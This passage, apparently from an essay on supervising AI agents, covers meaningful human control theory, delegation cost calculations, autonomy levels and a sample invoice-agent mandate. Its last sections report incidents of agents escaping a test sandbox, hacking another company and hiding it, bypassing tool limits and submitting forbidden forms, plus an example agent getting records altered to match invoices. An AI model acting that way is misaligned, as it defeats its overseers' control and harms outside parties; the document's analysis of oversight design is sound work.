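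In the military debate, Wood (2026) takes the same position further, arguing that people can have meaningful control even over weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, provided that those who deploy them know exactly where the weapons fail and set limits to match. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can limit the risk without watching the weapon, by keeping it away from construction sites and farmland or by using it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still out.

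This is persuasive for the anti-tank weapon, but it only partly applies to AI agents. Wood excludes systems that learn while in use, and regards narrow limits of time and place as a condition of responsible use. The weapon also has one way of recognising a target, so its weaknesses stay the same between launches. An AI agent chooses its method as it works. If it stops matching invoices by order number and starts using delivery dates, the accounts manager's list of known weaknesses is out of date. Firm limits on what the agent can do, such as a bank-enforced cap on payments, hold whichever method it chooses, but they only limit the damage.

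### Whether supervisors must see the work in progress

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people have to assess an agent's actions as it takes them, because some can be costly or irreversible. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who review only the output do not reliably catch the errors. Testing beforehand is not enough either. An agent is built to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list everything it might do, and testing long sequences of actions costs more than most organisations can afford.

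The rest of their paper shows how hard this is. A supervisor would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other programs, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. People who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents can also give reasons that are not what drove their actions, so a supervisor who reads the reasoning may still not learn how the agent is working. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the needs of the people overseeing them. They also warn that long use of AI erodes the skills oversight depends on (see "Keeping supervisors able to judge").

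Their argument succeeds against checking only finished results, but it does not show that a supervisor must watch the whole process. The secretary agent example suggests that watching could miss the problem anyway. Baum and colleagues also want people to step in during a run when a preset condition is met. The two groups disagree about harms for which nobody thought to set a condition. Mitchell and colleagues stress that nobody can foresee all of these harms. Baum and colleagues agree, but expect inspection to reveal them so that the principal can revise the terms.

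Which of them is right depends on how serious the first unforeseen harm is. If the accounts manager looks for patterns once a month, a new fault can affect up to 4,000 invoices before anyone notices. Weekly inspection would cut this to about 900. The company can recover most of the money either way, so inspecting the work afterwards may be enough. But if the secretary agent sends an unpublished manuscript to a rival, inspecting the work afterwards can't undo the disclosure. Someone has to see an irreversible action before it takes effect, or the agent must be unable to take it. Most agents take both reversible and irreversible actions, so the answer will often differ within a single piece of work.

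### The comparison with human managers

Managers have always answered for work whose steps they did not see, but their example may not apply to supervisors of AI agents. A manager who has not followed every step usually has the other three kinds of knowledge. An accounts manager who trained in the same profession as a clerk knows roughly how the clerk checks an invoice. After a few years the manager also knows which mistakes this clerk tends to make, and can ask about any payment that looks odd.

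As Baum and colleagues argue, a manager cannot count on these channels with an AI agent, and the evidence that agents misreport their own reasoning strengthens their argument. To be able to find out what the agent did, the manager therefore needs records that the agent did not write, such as the bank's list of payments or the emails that suppliers received.

A human subordinate can also be held responsible. A clerk can refuse an improper instruction or warn the manager about a practice the manager never asked about, and may be to blame for failing to do so. An AI agent may also refuse or warn if its developers have trained it to, but blaming it makes little sense. Because one fewer person can be held responsible, the supervisor, or whoever built and tested the agent, has to know some of what the company could once leave to the clerk.

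Still, the pilot's trust in the collision system is reasonable because inspectors whose job is to understand it have checked it. An accounts manager could rely on specialists in much the same way if they had tested the agent on this kind of work and told the manager what they found. Not knowing the method is much less troubling when the manager knows who does understand it and can reach them.

### When the method itself wrongs someone

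For some kinds of work, a supervisor could accept any method that produced the right result. If an agent adds a column of figures correctly, nobody has reason to care what order it added them in. But a method can wrong someone even when the result is exactly what the supervisor asked for.

Deception is the simplest example of wrongdoing that a manager who checks only results would miss. An invoice agent might find that suppliers answer queries faster if it falsely tells them that the company will cancel the order by Friday. Disputes would close sooner and every payment would be correct, so the agent would have improved by the manager's measures. But it would have lied to suppliers in the company's name, and the payment schedule would not show this.

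Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that could discriminate in a similarly hidden way. Applicants record answers to set questions on video, and a program scores them for traits such as creativity and willingness to learn, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The developers trained it on current employees' videos and performance reviews. Neither the applicants nor the employer receives an explanation of the scores. The employer wants good candidates and a more diverse workforce, and believes the program is less biased than people. But the program might favor applicants who resemble current employees, just as the wolf detector relied on snow. Even if everyone on the shortlist were excellent, the employer would not know whether the program had rejected others for their accent.

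An agent can breach confidence through a series of acts as well as through a single one. In another version of the secretary case, Baum and colleagues have the agent forward an unpublished manuscript whenever there is a local reason, such as a request from a correspondent in the field. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating far more widely than the head of the group would allow. The correspondents may all be satisfied, and the manuscript's authors may never find out.

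In all three cases, someone has a claim about how the agent treats them, whatever the result. A supervisor should add rules against lying, discriminating and disclosing secrets. But the supervisor must know what kinds of methods the agent might use to write such rules, and someone must be able to look at what the agent did to check whether it followed them.

A list of forbidden actions will not be enough either, because the same action can be right in one case and wrong in another. Baum and colleagues draw on the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another. For example, sending the manuscript to a co-author is part of the job, but sending it to a journalist may be a betrayal. So the agent needs to know the reason for the rule, and the supervisor needs a way to check that the agent applies it sensibly. The case for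 letting an agent choose its methods entirely on its own weakens the more it deals with people.

### Objections to tracking

Veluwenkamp accepts tracking as a condition of control but argues that its defenders have misunderstood which reasons count. A motivating reason is whatever a person acts on, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. People addicted to drugs act on their desires but lack control because they cannot respond to good reasons to stop. Tracking derives from theories of responsibility that explain such cases, so Veluwenkamp concludes that it too must concern normative reasons.

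On Veluwenkamp's reading, an agent that does whatever its supervisor wants may still fail the tracking condition. If the accounts manager wants to pay a supplier late out of spite, an agent that delays the payment is tracking the manager's wish and ignoring the reasons that a person in that job ought to act on. This is hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say that a commander can satisfy tracking while deliberately using a weapon for an unlawful attack. Veluwenkamp's reading sets a higher standard for supervisors, who have to know what the job requires as well as what they personally want.

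But it also creates a difficulty, which Veluwenkamp sets out in three premises. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm. Its defenders say tracking is important for this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the people in control. But some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone in the same circumstances. If that is true, a car that responds to the reason to avoid a collision tracks the operator's and the designer's reasons equally, and we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible. The account is therefore incompatible with these theories.

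Veluwenkamp offers three ways to avoid the problem: deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, go back to motivating reasons, or let tracing alone settle who is responsible. Baum and colleagues in effect take the first, arguing that the relevant reasons belong to a person through their role. The head of the research group has a duty of confidentiality as a member of the university, and a duty to mentor as the supervisor of those particular students. Baum and colleagues accept that their account therefore covers only cases where someone has such a role. This is a minor limitation at work, where someone nearly always does.

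Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility to tracing, which seems the better solution. A role shows who ought to be in control, but an accounts manager appointed yesterday has the role and all the reasons that come with it, yet knows nothing about the agent. If the agent happens to make exactly the payments this manager should want, it is behaving well, but the manager can't take credit for that.

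The relevant reasons also may not settle what the agent should do. Baum and colleagues accept that two careful people in the same role could set different priorities, and that an agent will meet cases in which nobody has told it which consideration comes first. An agent that holds a disputed invoice and one that pays the undisputed part may both be tracking the company's reasons. Inspection can reveal such choices and let the manager make them from then on. Until then, the agent makes them, so the manager needs to know roughly which choices the company's instructions leave open.

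Wood objects that tracking demands too much, because a person can be careless and still be in control. In Wood's example, a thermostat uses sensors and machine learning to keep an office comfortable for its owner, who cannot readily see how it arrives at a setting. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. A colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting and finds the room dangerously cold. The thermostat has not tracked the moral reason to keep the room warm, but on Wood's view the owner controlled it all along and simply forgot about the colleague.

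Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer, because by "system" they mean the people and the devices together. The thermostat does not have to understand illness if its owner can be relied on to turn it up. But Wood is right that an outcome can be bad even when nobody has lost control. The example is less helpful for AI agents, because even this thermostat can change only the temperature, and only towards a level of comfort its owner chose. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload their will onto. An agent that decides how much a supplier's goodwill is worth, when nobody has raised the question, looks closer to the second kind.

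### Whether the standard is too vague or too weak

Some critics think the phrase "meaningful human control" cannot settle this question. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. They also describe how the philosopher Robbins examines each word to show how many things the phrase can mean. The human might be the designer, the operator, the person affected or a government, and the control might be over the training data, the outputs or the decision to use the system at all.

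Wood criticises campaigners in the military debate who define meaningful control as direct human control over each individual attack. Wood argues that this definition turns an apparent condition on the use of autonomous weapons into a ban, and would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Under its 2025 draft, as Wood quotes it, the effects of such weapons should be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. A commander could meet that requirement without knowing every step, because it concerns the weapons' effects.

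The critics are right that the phrase is ambiguous, mostly because it leaves unclear what someone is supposed to control. The accounts manager deliberately gave up control over how the agent handles individual invoices. The manager can still control the monthly run if refusing to sign would stop it and the manager has learned enough about the run to know when to refuse. The manager can also control the agent's way of working by knowing what kind of method it uses and where it tends to fail, and by changing its instructions when a pattern looks wrong. With a reasonably precise description like this, people can check whether a given manager has control, whatever they call it.

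The charge that the standard is too weak is harder to answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how responsive a system must be, and to whose reasons, depends on the setting and its norms. The theory therefore cannot settle how many wrong payments are too many, or whether an employer may use the hiring program at all. They also say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. If the accounts manager orders the agent to pay small suppliers late because they can't risk complaining, and checks every week that it has done so, the manager may well meet their conditions for control.

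## Deciding which work to hand over

The more harm an agent could do, the more its supervisor needs to know about its method, so good supervision starts with choosing the right work to delegate. A company can usually hand over part of a job. For example, the accounts manager could let the agent match invoices and write to suppliers, but leave changes of bank details to a clerk.

Five factors matter most:

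- The cost of an error. The same fault in an agent might cause a duplicate payment of €50 or one of €200,000.
- The ease of checking. Anyone can add up a column of figures again, but judging a market forecast may mean redoing much of the work.
- Reversibility. A company can usually recover an overpayment from a regular supplier, but it can't take back a confidential document.
- How contested the goal is. Managers agree that each supplier should receive the right amount, but perhaps not on whom to pay first when cash is short.
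- Whether a rule or a profession requires a named person to sign. A doctor or an engineer may have to approve the result personally, however good the agent is.

### Comparing the costs

The first three factors fit into a rough calculation. Delegating a task by goal is worthwhile when

specification cost + checking cost + p(1 − d)L < cost of doing the work by hand

Here p is the chance that the agent makes an error, d is the share of errors that the checks catch, and L is the loss from an error that nobody catches. L is lower if the company can reverse the error and get its money back. The specification cost is the cost of writing the instructions, divided by the number of items they cover. The cost of doing the work by hand should include the expected loss from people's mistakes, since otherwise the comparison is biased against the agent.

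Suppose the wholesale company has an Irish branch that pays its suppliers in euros. For an ordinary invoice, the instructions cost €0.25 and a quick check costs €1. The agent gets one invoice in 100 wrong, the check catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs €500. All these figures are invented. The cost of delegating is

0.25 + 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 × 500 = €3.25

Doing the same invoice by hand costs €6, so the branch should delegate it.

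For a large payment, an uncaught error would cost €200,000. The agent is ten times as reliable on these, with one error in 1,000, and the check again catches 60%. Uncaught errors therefore cost an average of 0.001 × 0.4 × 200,000 = €80 per payment, not counting the cost of instructions and checks. Handling the payment manually costs €40, with €20 for staff time and €20 for the one-in-10,000 chance of an equally expensive mistake, so the branch should keep this work with people.

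The formula leaves out the cost of repairing the errors that the check catches. This cost is small for the ordinary invoice, at €0.18 if each repair costs €30, but it would be large for an agent that often fails. The formula also leaves out harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a lie told to a supplier in the company's name. Because it uses averages, it gives no extra weight to a small chance of ruin. An average loss of €80 therefore understates the risk to a firm that could not survive losing €200,000.

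### How many errors the checks catch

For the large payment, the decision depends on d, the share of errors the check catches. If the check caught 90% of errors instead of 60%, the expected loss would fall from €80 to €20. The agent would then be cheaper as long as instructions and checking together cost less than €20. A manager who assumes 90% when the true figure is 60% will delegate payments that the branch should have kept.

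For the ordinary invoice, delegation is cheaper if the check catches more than 5% of errors. But the check pays for itself only if it catches at least 20%, because it costs €1 per invoice and the expected loss without it is €5.

Organisations usually assume a value for d and seldom measure it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that they have to measure it in the arrangement they actually use, because people checking AI output miss errors and sometimes turn correct output into wrong output. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. ("Keeping supervisors able to judge" explains how to measure d.)

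For some errors d is zero, however careful the checker is. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference to a paper that does not exist. It can look exactly like a real one, so a checker cannot detect it by reading the document alone and has to search the literature. How easy work is to check therefore depends partly on whether the checker will have anything to check it against.

Checks may also catch the cheap errors and miss the expensive ones. Suppose that at the Irish branch 90 of every 100 errors are slips that cost €50 each and ten are false invoices that cost €4,550 each. The average error still costs €500. If the check catches 60 of the slips and none of the false invoices, d is still 60%, but the average uncaught error now costs €1,175. The cost of delegating an ordinary invoice rises from €3.25 to €5.95, only five cents less than doing it by hand.

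### Tiers of task

The formula can't account for the other two factors. People who disagree about what the work is for will also disagree about what counts as an error, so they have no agreed p or L. And if the law requires a doctor's signature, the hospital has to get one even if an agent would be cheaper.

Li and colleagues cover these factors too, grading work on four dimensions: how far someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. From these grades they derive five tiers, which differ in where the work needs an "anchor", a point where information or judgment comes in from outside the system's own records.

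| Tier | Examples | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, reconciling settlements | They review the specification and the checking program beforehand, and need few or no checks during the run |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommending, classifying, sorting content | They audit samples and monitor the results |
| 3. Long-chain and open-ended | Long-running agents, autonomous driving | They check at intervals and before irreversible actions, and set up automatic safeguards where people would be too slow |
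| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals, curricula | They set and revise the goal, with analysis and advice from AI |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, judicial decisions, safety-critical engineering releases | An answerable person signs where the rules require it |

Parts of the same job can fall into different tiers. In Li and colleagues' example of a coding agent, checking that the code compiles is Tier 1, and testing samples of its wider behaviour is Tier 2. A long series of edits and tests is Tier 3, an unsettled question about what the software should do is Tier 4, and a release that needs a regulator's formal sign-off is Tier 5. A supervisor therefore has to grade each part separately. For the accounts manager, comparing an invoice total with an order is close to Tier 1, while deciding whether to pay small suppliers early is Tier 4.

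For Tier 3, Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks can be. Suppose each step has at least a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were, and the supervisor wants at least an even chance of no errors between two checks. The checks can then be up to 13 steps apart, because 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 is about 0.49. With 99% reliability, the limit rises to 68 steps, so a supervisor can reasonably give a more reliable agent longer runs.

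This calculation also depends heavily on the share of errors the checks catch. For a task of 100 steps with a check every 13, Li and colleagues put the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place at no more than 3.8%, assuming that each check corrects 99% of the errors present. If each check corrected only 60%, the rate at the Irish branch, the upper limit under the same formula would be 82%.

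Li and colleagues draw on mathematical logic to show that a monitor can't always tell from a system's own records whether the system has drifted from its goal. Some checks therefore need outside information, but this doesn't show that a person has to supply it, and Li and colleagues accept that organisations can automate much of the checking. The reason to keep people in Tiers 4 and 5 is instead their authority, which an agent doesn't acquire by becoming more reliable. As agents improve, supervisors can expect to hand over more of the work in the first three tiers, but they have less reason to expect this in the last two. The grades are rough, since Li and colleagues use only high, medium and low and regard them as matters of judgment.

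### How much freedom to allow

Having chosen the work, the supervisor still has to decide how closely to take part in it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels, each named after the user's role. They apply all five to the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States:

- Operator (Level 1). The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises documents on request and helps to complete code. This suits high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise.
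- Collaborator (Level 2). The user and the agent plan together and divide the work. The user might have the agent read the reports, keep the data analysis, and take over the agent's part at any time. This suits tasks that the agent does unreliably or that people want to learn.
- Consultant (Level 3). The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
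- Approver (Level 4). The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. It chooses the report's format and asks the user to confirm it. This suits work with many low-stakes decisions.
- Observer (Level 5). The agent produces the report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot change its course.

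People start to delegate by goal at about the consultant level, where the agent takes over most of the planning. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that people make the result worse by intervening.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the agent's model, tools and surroundings are the same at all five levels. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. So a company that installs a better model does not have to give it more freedom.

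This usefully corrects the idea that autonomy simply grows with capability, but people may not end up with the level that the designer chose. An approver who consents to everything without reading it has become an observer, perhaps without realising it. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at Level 4. The accounts manager who signs a run of 4,000 payments every month risks doing the same.

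The user's role is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They distinguish what an agent has the authority to change, how long its tasks and permissions last, and how directly it affects the real world. Two agents might both work under an approver, one drafting letters and the other holding the company's banking credentials. Feng and colleagues partly allow for this by treating an agent's tools separately from its autonomy. The supervisor therefore has to decide both the user's role and what the agent can access.

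Zhu and Cai propose that organisations widen an agent's scope only where they have evidence that its authority has limits, that someone will detect its failures, and that it can recover safely. The accounts manager might start the agent on small invoices from long-standing suppliers and add larger ones after finding out how many errors the checks miss.

### Telecom networks and process plants

Telecom operators and process manufacturers, such as chemical companies, have written down how much they are prepared to leave to automatic systems. Both use scales from 0 to 5, but the levels do not correspond to each other or to those of Feng and colleagues.

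Telecom operators have adopted a close equivalent of delegation by goal. They call a stated goal an "intent", which *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), from the industry association TM Forum, describes as "the 'what' not the 'how'". ETSI's technical specification *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024) divides running a network into five kinds of task: handling intents, collecting data, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. At Level 3, people still share in the analysis and the decisions. At Level 4, people share only in handling intents, and the system does the rest. At every level, a decision that people have reviewed overrides a conflicting decision by the system.

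ETSI's specification defines intent handling as translating what an operator or customer wants into detailed operations and reporting whether the network has achieved it. People could apparently still choose the goal at Level 5 under that definition. By contrast, Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* describes Level 5 as the point where the system sets its own intents.

TM Forum also says that when a Level 4 network repairs its own faults, people should still make necessary site visits, such as for work on hardware, and review high-risk commands. Few operators have reached Level 4. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, TM Forum found in March 2026 that most were between Levels 2 and 3, while a study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum considers its own assessment tool too subjective, which may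 explain part of the gap. China Mobile, one of the leaders, reports that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut average repair times by 30%.

Process manufacturers decide which work to hand over based on operating conditions. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes a scale developed by two associations of companies that use industrial automation. At Level 3, selected parts of a plant run partly by themselves, and people step in when conditions go outside a defined range. At Level 4, selected parts run by themselves between planned shutdowns, and at Level 5 the whole plant does. Litjens and colleagues say that safety must not be compromised.

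Government guidance is stricter about which systems may take control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. The voluntary guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. One reason is that models can make up plausible but false information, which should matter less as models improve. Another is that a fault in an active control system can escalate before operators notice it, and a better model does not give them more time to react.

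The work handed to an AI can be narrow. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that in 2022 an AI controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted two of the column's valves by hand. The controller kept the product within specification and cut steam use by 40%, and ENEOS adopted it permanently in 2023. The article says the trial ran without operator intervention, but *An autonomous plant requires more than just technology*, by Yokogawa, which helped develop the controller, reports that people had to intervene when the air temperature changed suddenly. A Level 3 plant keeps people available for unusual conditions like this.

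Network operators and chemical plants delegate differently largely because their errors differ in how easily they can be reversed and how much harm they can do. A network operator can often reverse a bad setting and see from its measurements whether service has returned, so it can leave most decisions to the system and list the exceptions. A chemical plant also has good instruments, but a mistake there can injure people, so its operators define the conditions in which the system may act and make all other decisions themselves. An accounts department has fewer instruments than either, but it could use both approaches. The agent might pay invoices under €1,000 from suppliers the company has paid for at least a year, while a person reviews every change of bank details, regardless of the invoice amount.

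## Stating the goal and its limits

Once a company has decided which work to hand over, someone has to tell the agent what to achieve without telling it how. They do this in a document called the agent's mandate, or what Baum and colleagues call its "normative agenda". The mandate rules out some methods and gives the agent reasons for choosing among the rest.

### The four parts of a mandate

Baum and colleagues expect a mandate for real work to contain four kinds of content, beginning with the purposes of the work and their order of priority when they conflict. This order is often more informative to an agent than the purposes themselves. Any company wants to pay its suppliers correctly, promptly and cheaply, but the agent needs to know whether paying the right amount a week late is better than paying the wrong amount on time.

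Boundaries of authority define which actions the agent may take, which tools and data it may use, which outside parties it may deal with, and on what conditions. Open Agent AI Security's *Worker Remit*, a sample document for an invoice agent, lists the permitted actions as software functions, such as retrieving an invoice, rejecting it with a stated reason or sending it to a person for review. Programmers can turn such a list directly into permissions, but it needs careful reading. In the sample, approving an invoice also triggers the payment, so a company that wants a person to release the money would have to split that function in two.

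Considerations are the distal reasons behind the work, written down for cases that the rules do not settle. Many come with the writer's role, so the accounts manager can find most of them by asking what someone in that job owes and to whom: accurate books to the company, fair dealing to suppliers, a clear record to the auditor. Baum and colleagues want the mandate to state them as reasons, because one reason can give way to another. For example, "Small suppliers depend on prompt payment" is a reason to pay a small supplier early but not to pay an invoice forged in its name, whereas the rule "Always pay small suppliers early" would cover both.

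Escalation triggers are the conditions under which the agent must stop and refer the matter to a person. They can apply to a single case, such as when the agent is unsure, the case is of a new kind or a lot of money is at stake. They can also apply to drift across many cases. An agent that processes invoices one at a time may not detect that late payments have doubled since last month, so a separate program usually has to count them.

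### The invoice agent's mandate

A full mandate for the wholesale company's agent might read as follows.

Purposes, in order of priority:

1. Pay each supplier what the company owes and no more.
2. Pay by the due date, or within 14 days if the supplier is on the small-supplier list.
3. Keep suppliers willing to deal with the company.
4. Save staff time.

Boundaries:

- You may read invoices, orders, warehouse records and the supplier file, write to suppliers at the addresses on file about their invoices, and add payments to the schedule. Anything else needs a clerk's approval.
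- Without approval, schedule only payments of up to £1,000 to suppliers the company has paid for at least a year.
- Never release a payment, change bank details or add a supplier.
- Never change an order or a warehouse record, or ask anyone to change one so that an invoice will match.
- Tell suppliers nothing false, make no threats, and do not reveal one supplier's prices to another.
- The same limits apply to any other agent or program that you use.

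Considerations:

- A disagreement about part of an invoice is no reason to make the supplier wait for the rest.
- Late payment hurts small suppliers more than large ones.
- A difference of a few pounds is rarely worth a query, but the same difference on every invoice is.
- The auditor must be able to see why the company made each payment.

Stop and refer the case to a clerk when:

- the bank details on an invoice differ from those on file;
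- the company may already have paid the invoice;
- a supplier has not answered a query within five working days;
- the case is of a kind that this document does not cover;
- you cannot finish the work within these limits. Say so, and leave it unfinished. The company will treat this as a correct result.

Stop scheduling payments and call the accounts manager when more than 3% of the week's payments to small suppliers are late.

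This mandate doesn't specify how to match an invoice to an order, which records to search first or how to word a query. The agent can change its method without anyone rewriting the mandate, provided the new method stays within the same limits.

### Making the mandate binding

Writing a mandate does not ensure that an agent will follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism for keeping an agent to its mandate, and they expect people to combine them. Alignment, which includes training and instructions, makes the agent inclined to follow the mandate. Internal containment restricts the agent through its own software, whatever its inclinations, for example by gating the use of certain tools. External containment restricts the agent from outside, through restricted computer environments, limits on network access, and monitors that can halt a run or call a person.

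Zhu and Cai place spending limits, approval gates and password handling in the "harness", the software that connects a model to the outside world. Permissions set there do not depend on the model's quality, so even a careful model has access to everything a permissive harness allows.

A limit is most reliable when it is checked at the point where the action takes effect. Fortune (2026) describes such a check for agents that shop online. The retailer compares each proposed purchase with a signed record of what the user authorised, and refuses the sale if the user ruled out buying, even when the agent has wider access to the account. The original limit still applies if the agent passes the job to another agent. The wholesale company could do something similar by giving its bank a list of approved accounts.

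A monitor can also act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches tests of Anthropic's models in real time. When it detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, the program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

These mechanisms do not work equally well for every part of the mandate:

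| Part of the mandate | Training and instructions | Permissions | Outside monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The agent reads the order of priority before each run | Little help, since no permission can make an agent prefer accuracy to speed | A weekly report counts overpayments and late payments |
| Boundaries | The agent reads what it may and may not do | The agent's account cannot release payments or edit the supplier file | The bank refuses payments to accounts that are not on the approved list |
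| Considerations | The agent weighs them when no rule settles the case | Little help | A report compares late payments to small and large suppliers |
| Escalation triggers | The agent refers cases it is unsure about | The software sends any payment over £1,000 to a clerk | A separate program compares bank details and counts late payments |

A company can enforce many of the boundaries and triggers, but for purposes and considerations it relies on the agent's judgment and can only check the results. If a mistake would be intolerable, the manager should therefore write a boundary that software can enforce rather than a consideration. Some boundaries are still hard to enforce. If an agent is allowed to write to suppliers, for example, no permission setting can stop it from writing something false, so someone has to read a sample of its letters.

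### Two rounds of revision

The accounts manager would probably not write this mandate on the first attempt. Suppose the company starts with 600 overdue invoices and the first draft reads: "Clear the backlog by the end of the month. Do not schedule any payment above £10,000, and do not change bank details."

By the end of the month the backlog is gone. The manager then compares the payments with the warehouse records and finds that 210 of the 600 invoices had been waiting because the supplier had billed for more than the warehouse received. The agent paid them all in full without breaking either limit, overpaying by an average of £45 each, or £9,450 in total. Paying a doubtful invoice clears it at once, while disputing it can take weeks, so the draft favoured the payments that the manager would have wanted to stop.

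In the first revision, the manager drops the word "backlog" and tells the agent to pay each supplier what the company owes, and no more, by the due date. The agent must hold any invoice that does not match both the order and the warehouse record until the supplier resolves the difference. The manager also lowers the limit for payments without approval to £1,000.

After the second month, the records showed no overpayments, but 320 of the month's 4,000 invoices were paid late. Small suppliers were paid late on 200 of their 1,000 invoices (20%), and large suppliers on 120 of their 3,000 (4%). Many small suppliers have nobody whose job is to answer queries, so their invoices stayed on hold longer. A typical late invoice was for £600, of which £30 was in dispute, so the company was withholding about £192,000 over disagreements about £9,600. In 14 other cases, the agent had asked the warehouse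 to change its record to match the invoice, and the warehouse had done so without recounting the goods, so the records may have missed some overpayments.

The second revision produces the mandate set out above. The manager replaces the rule to hold every mismatched invoice with the consideration about undisputed money, and adds the 14-day target, the ban on altering records and the trigger for late payments. The manager also starts signing a short weekly payment run for small suppliers, because a monthly run could not meet the target.

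Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral because each round leaves the mandate more detailed and better tested. They expect inspection to reveal commitments that people held but had not written down, as the manager did about small suppliers. It also reveals choices that the mandate left open, such as whether to hold a whole invoice or only the disputed part, and gives the people affected a chance to object. For example, a supplier who has waited six weeks for an undisputed £570 might have explained the problem before it appeared in any report.

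The manager can test a new draft without waiting a month. Baum and colleagues suggest trying drafts in simulations or closed test runs. The company could have the agent reprocess last month's invoices under the new text, with payments and letters switched off, and compare the two schedules. This would have exposed the 210 overpayments before any money went out. It would not have exposed the slow replies from small suppliers, because no letters would have been sent.

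Rewriting or adding to the mandate helps only if its text was at fault. Baum and colleagues call this a "specification failure" and distinguish it from three others. In a translation failure, the system cannot put the mandate into a form that the agent can use, or a revision never reaches the agent. In a compliance failure, the agent has the mandate but does not act on it. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the work with the mandate.

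### Why agents meet goals in unwanted ways

Instructions between people depend on unstated assumptions. The accounts manager never wrote that clearing an invoice means settling it correctly, because a clerk would already have known. A previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a model that deletes all the files when a user asks it to tidy their computer desktop. More capable models make fewer mistakes this crude, but they also do longer and less familiar work, in which people leave more unsaid.

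Another cause is using a measure in place of the real aim. The number of overdue invoices is a fair sign of how well a company treats its suppliers, as long as nobody is trying to lower the number itself. Once an agent tries to lower it, the number can fall even as the company treats its suppliers worse.

A serious case of this kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to isolate. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*, the agents escaped, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that helped them score higher. OpenAI wanted the score only as a measure of the models' skill. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that roughly 700 agents were involved and that they sometimes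 tried to hide what they had done.

Agents may also treat a restriction as one more problem to solve. People want an agent to keep trying when a website is down or a file is missing. But a refusal, a fee or a form it should not submit also keeps the agent from finishing its task, and it may try to get around these in the same way. The invoice agent did this when it asked the warehouse to change its records.

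Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases from tests and internal work in which Claude models ran commands on an outside organisation's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

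The best-known case resulted more from an unstated assumption. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police treated the tip as spam and did not act on it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

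In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The instructions already stated the limit, so better wording might not have helped, but a permission setting that blocked submissions would have.

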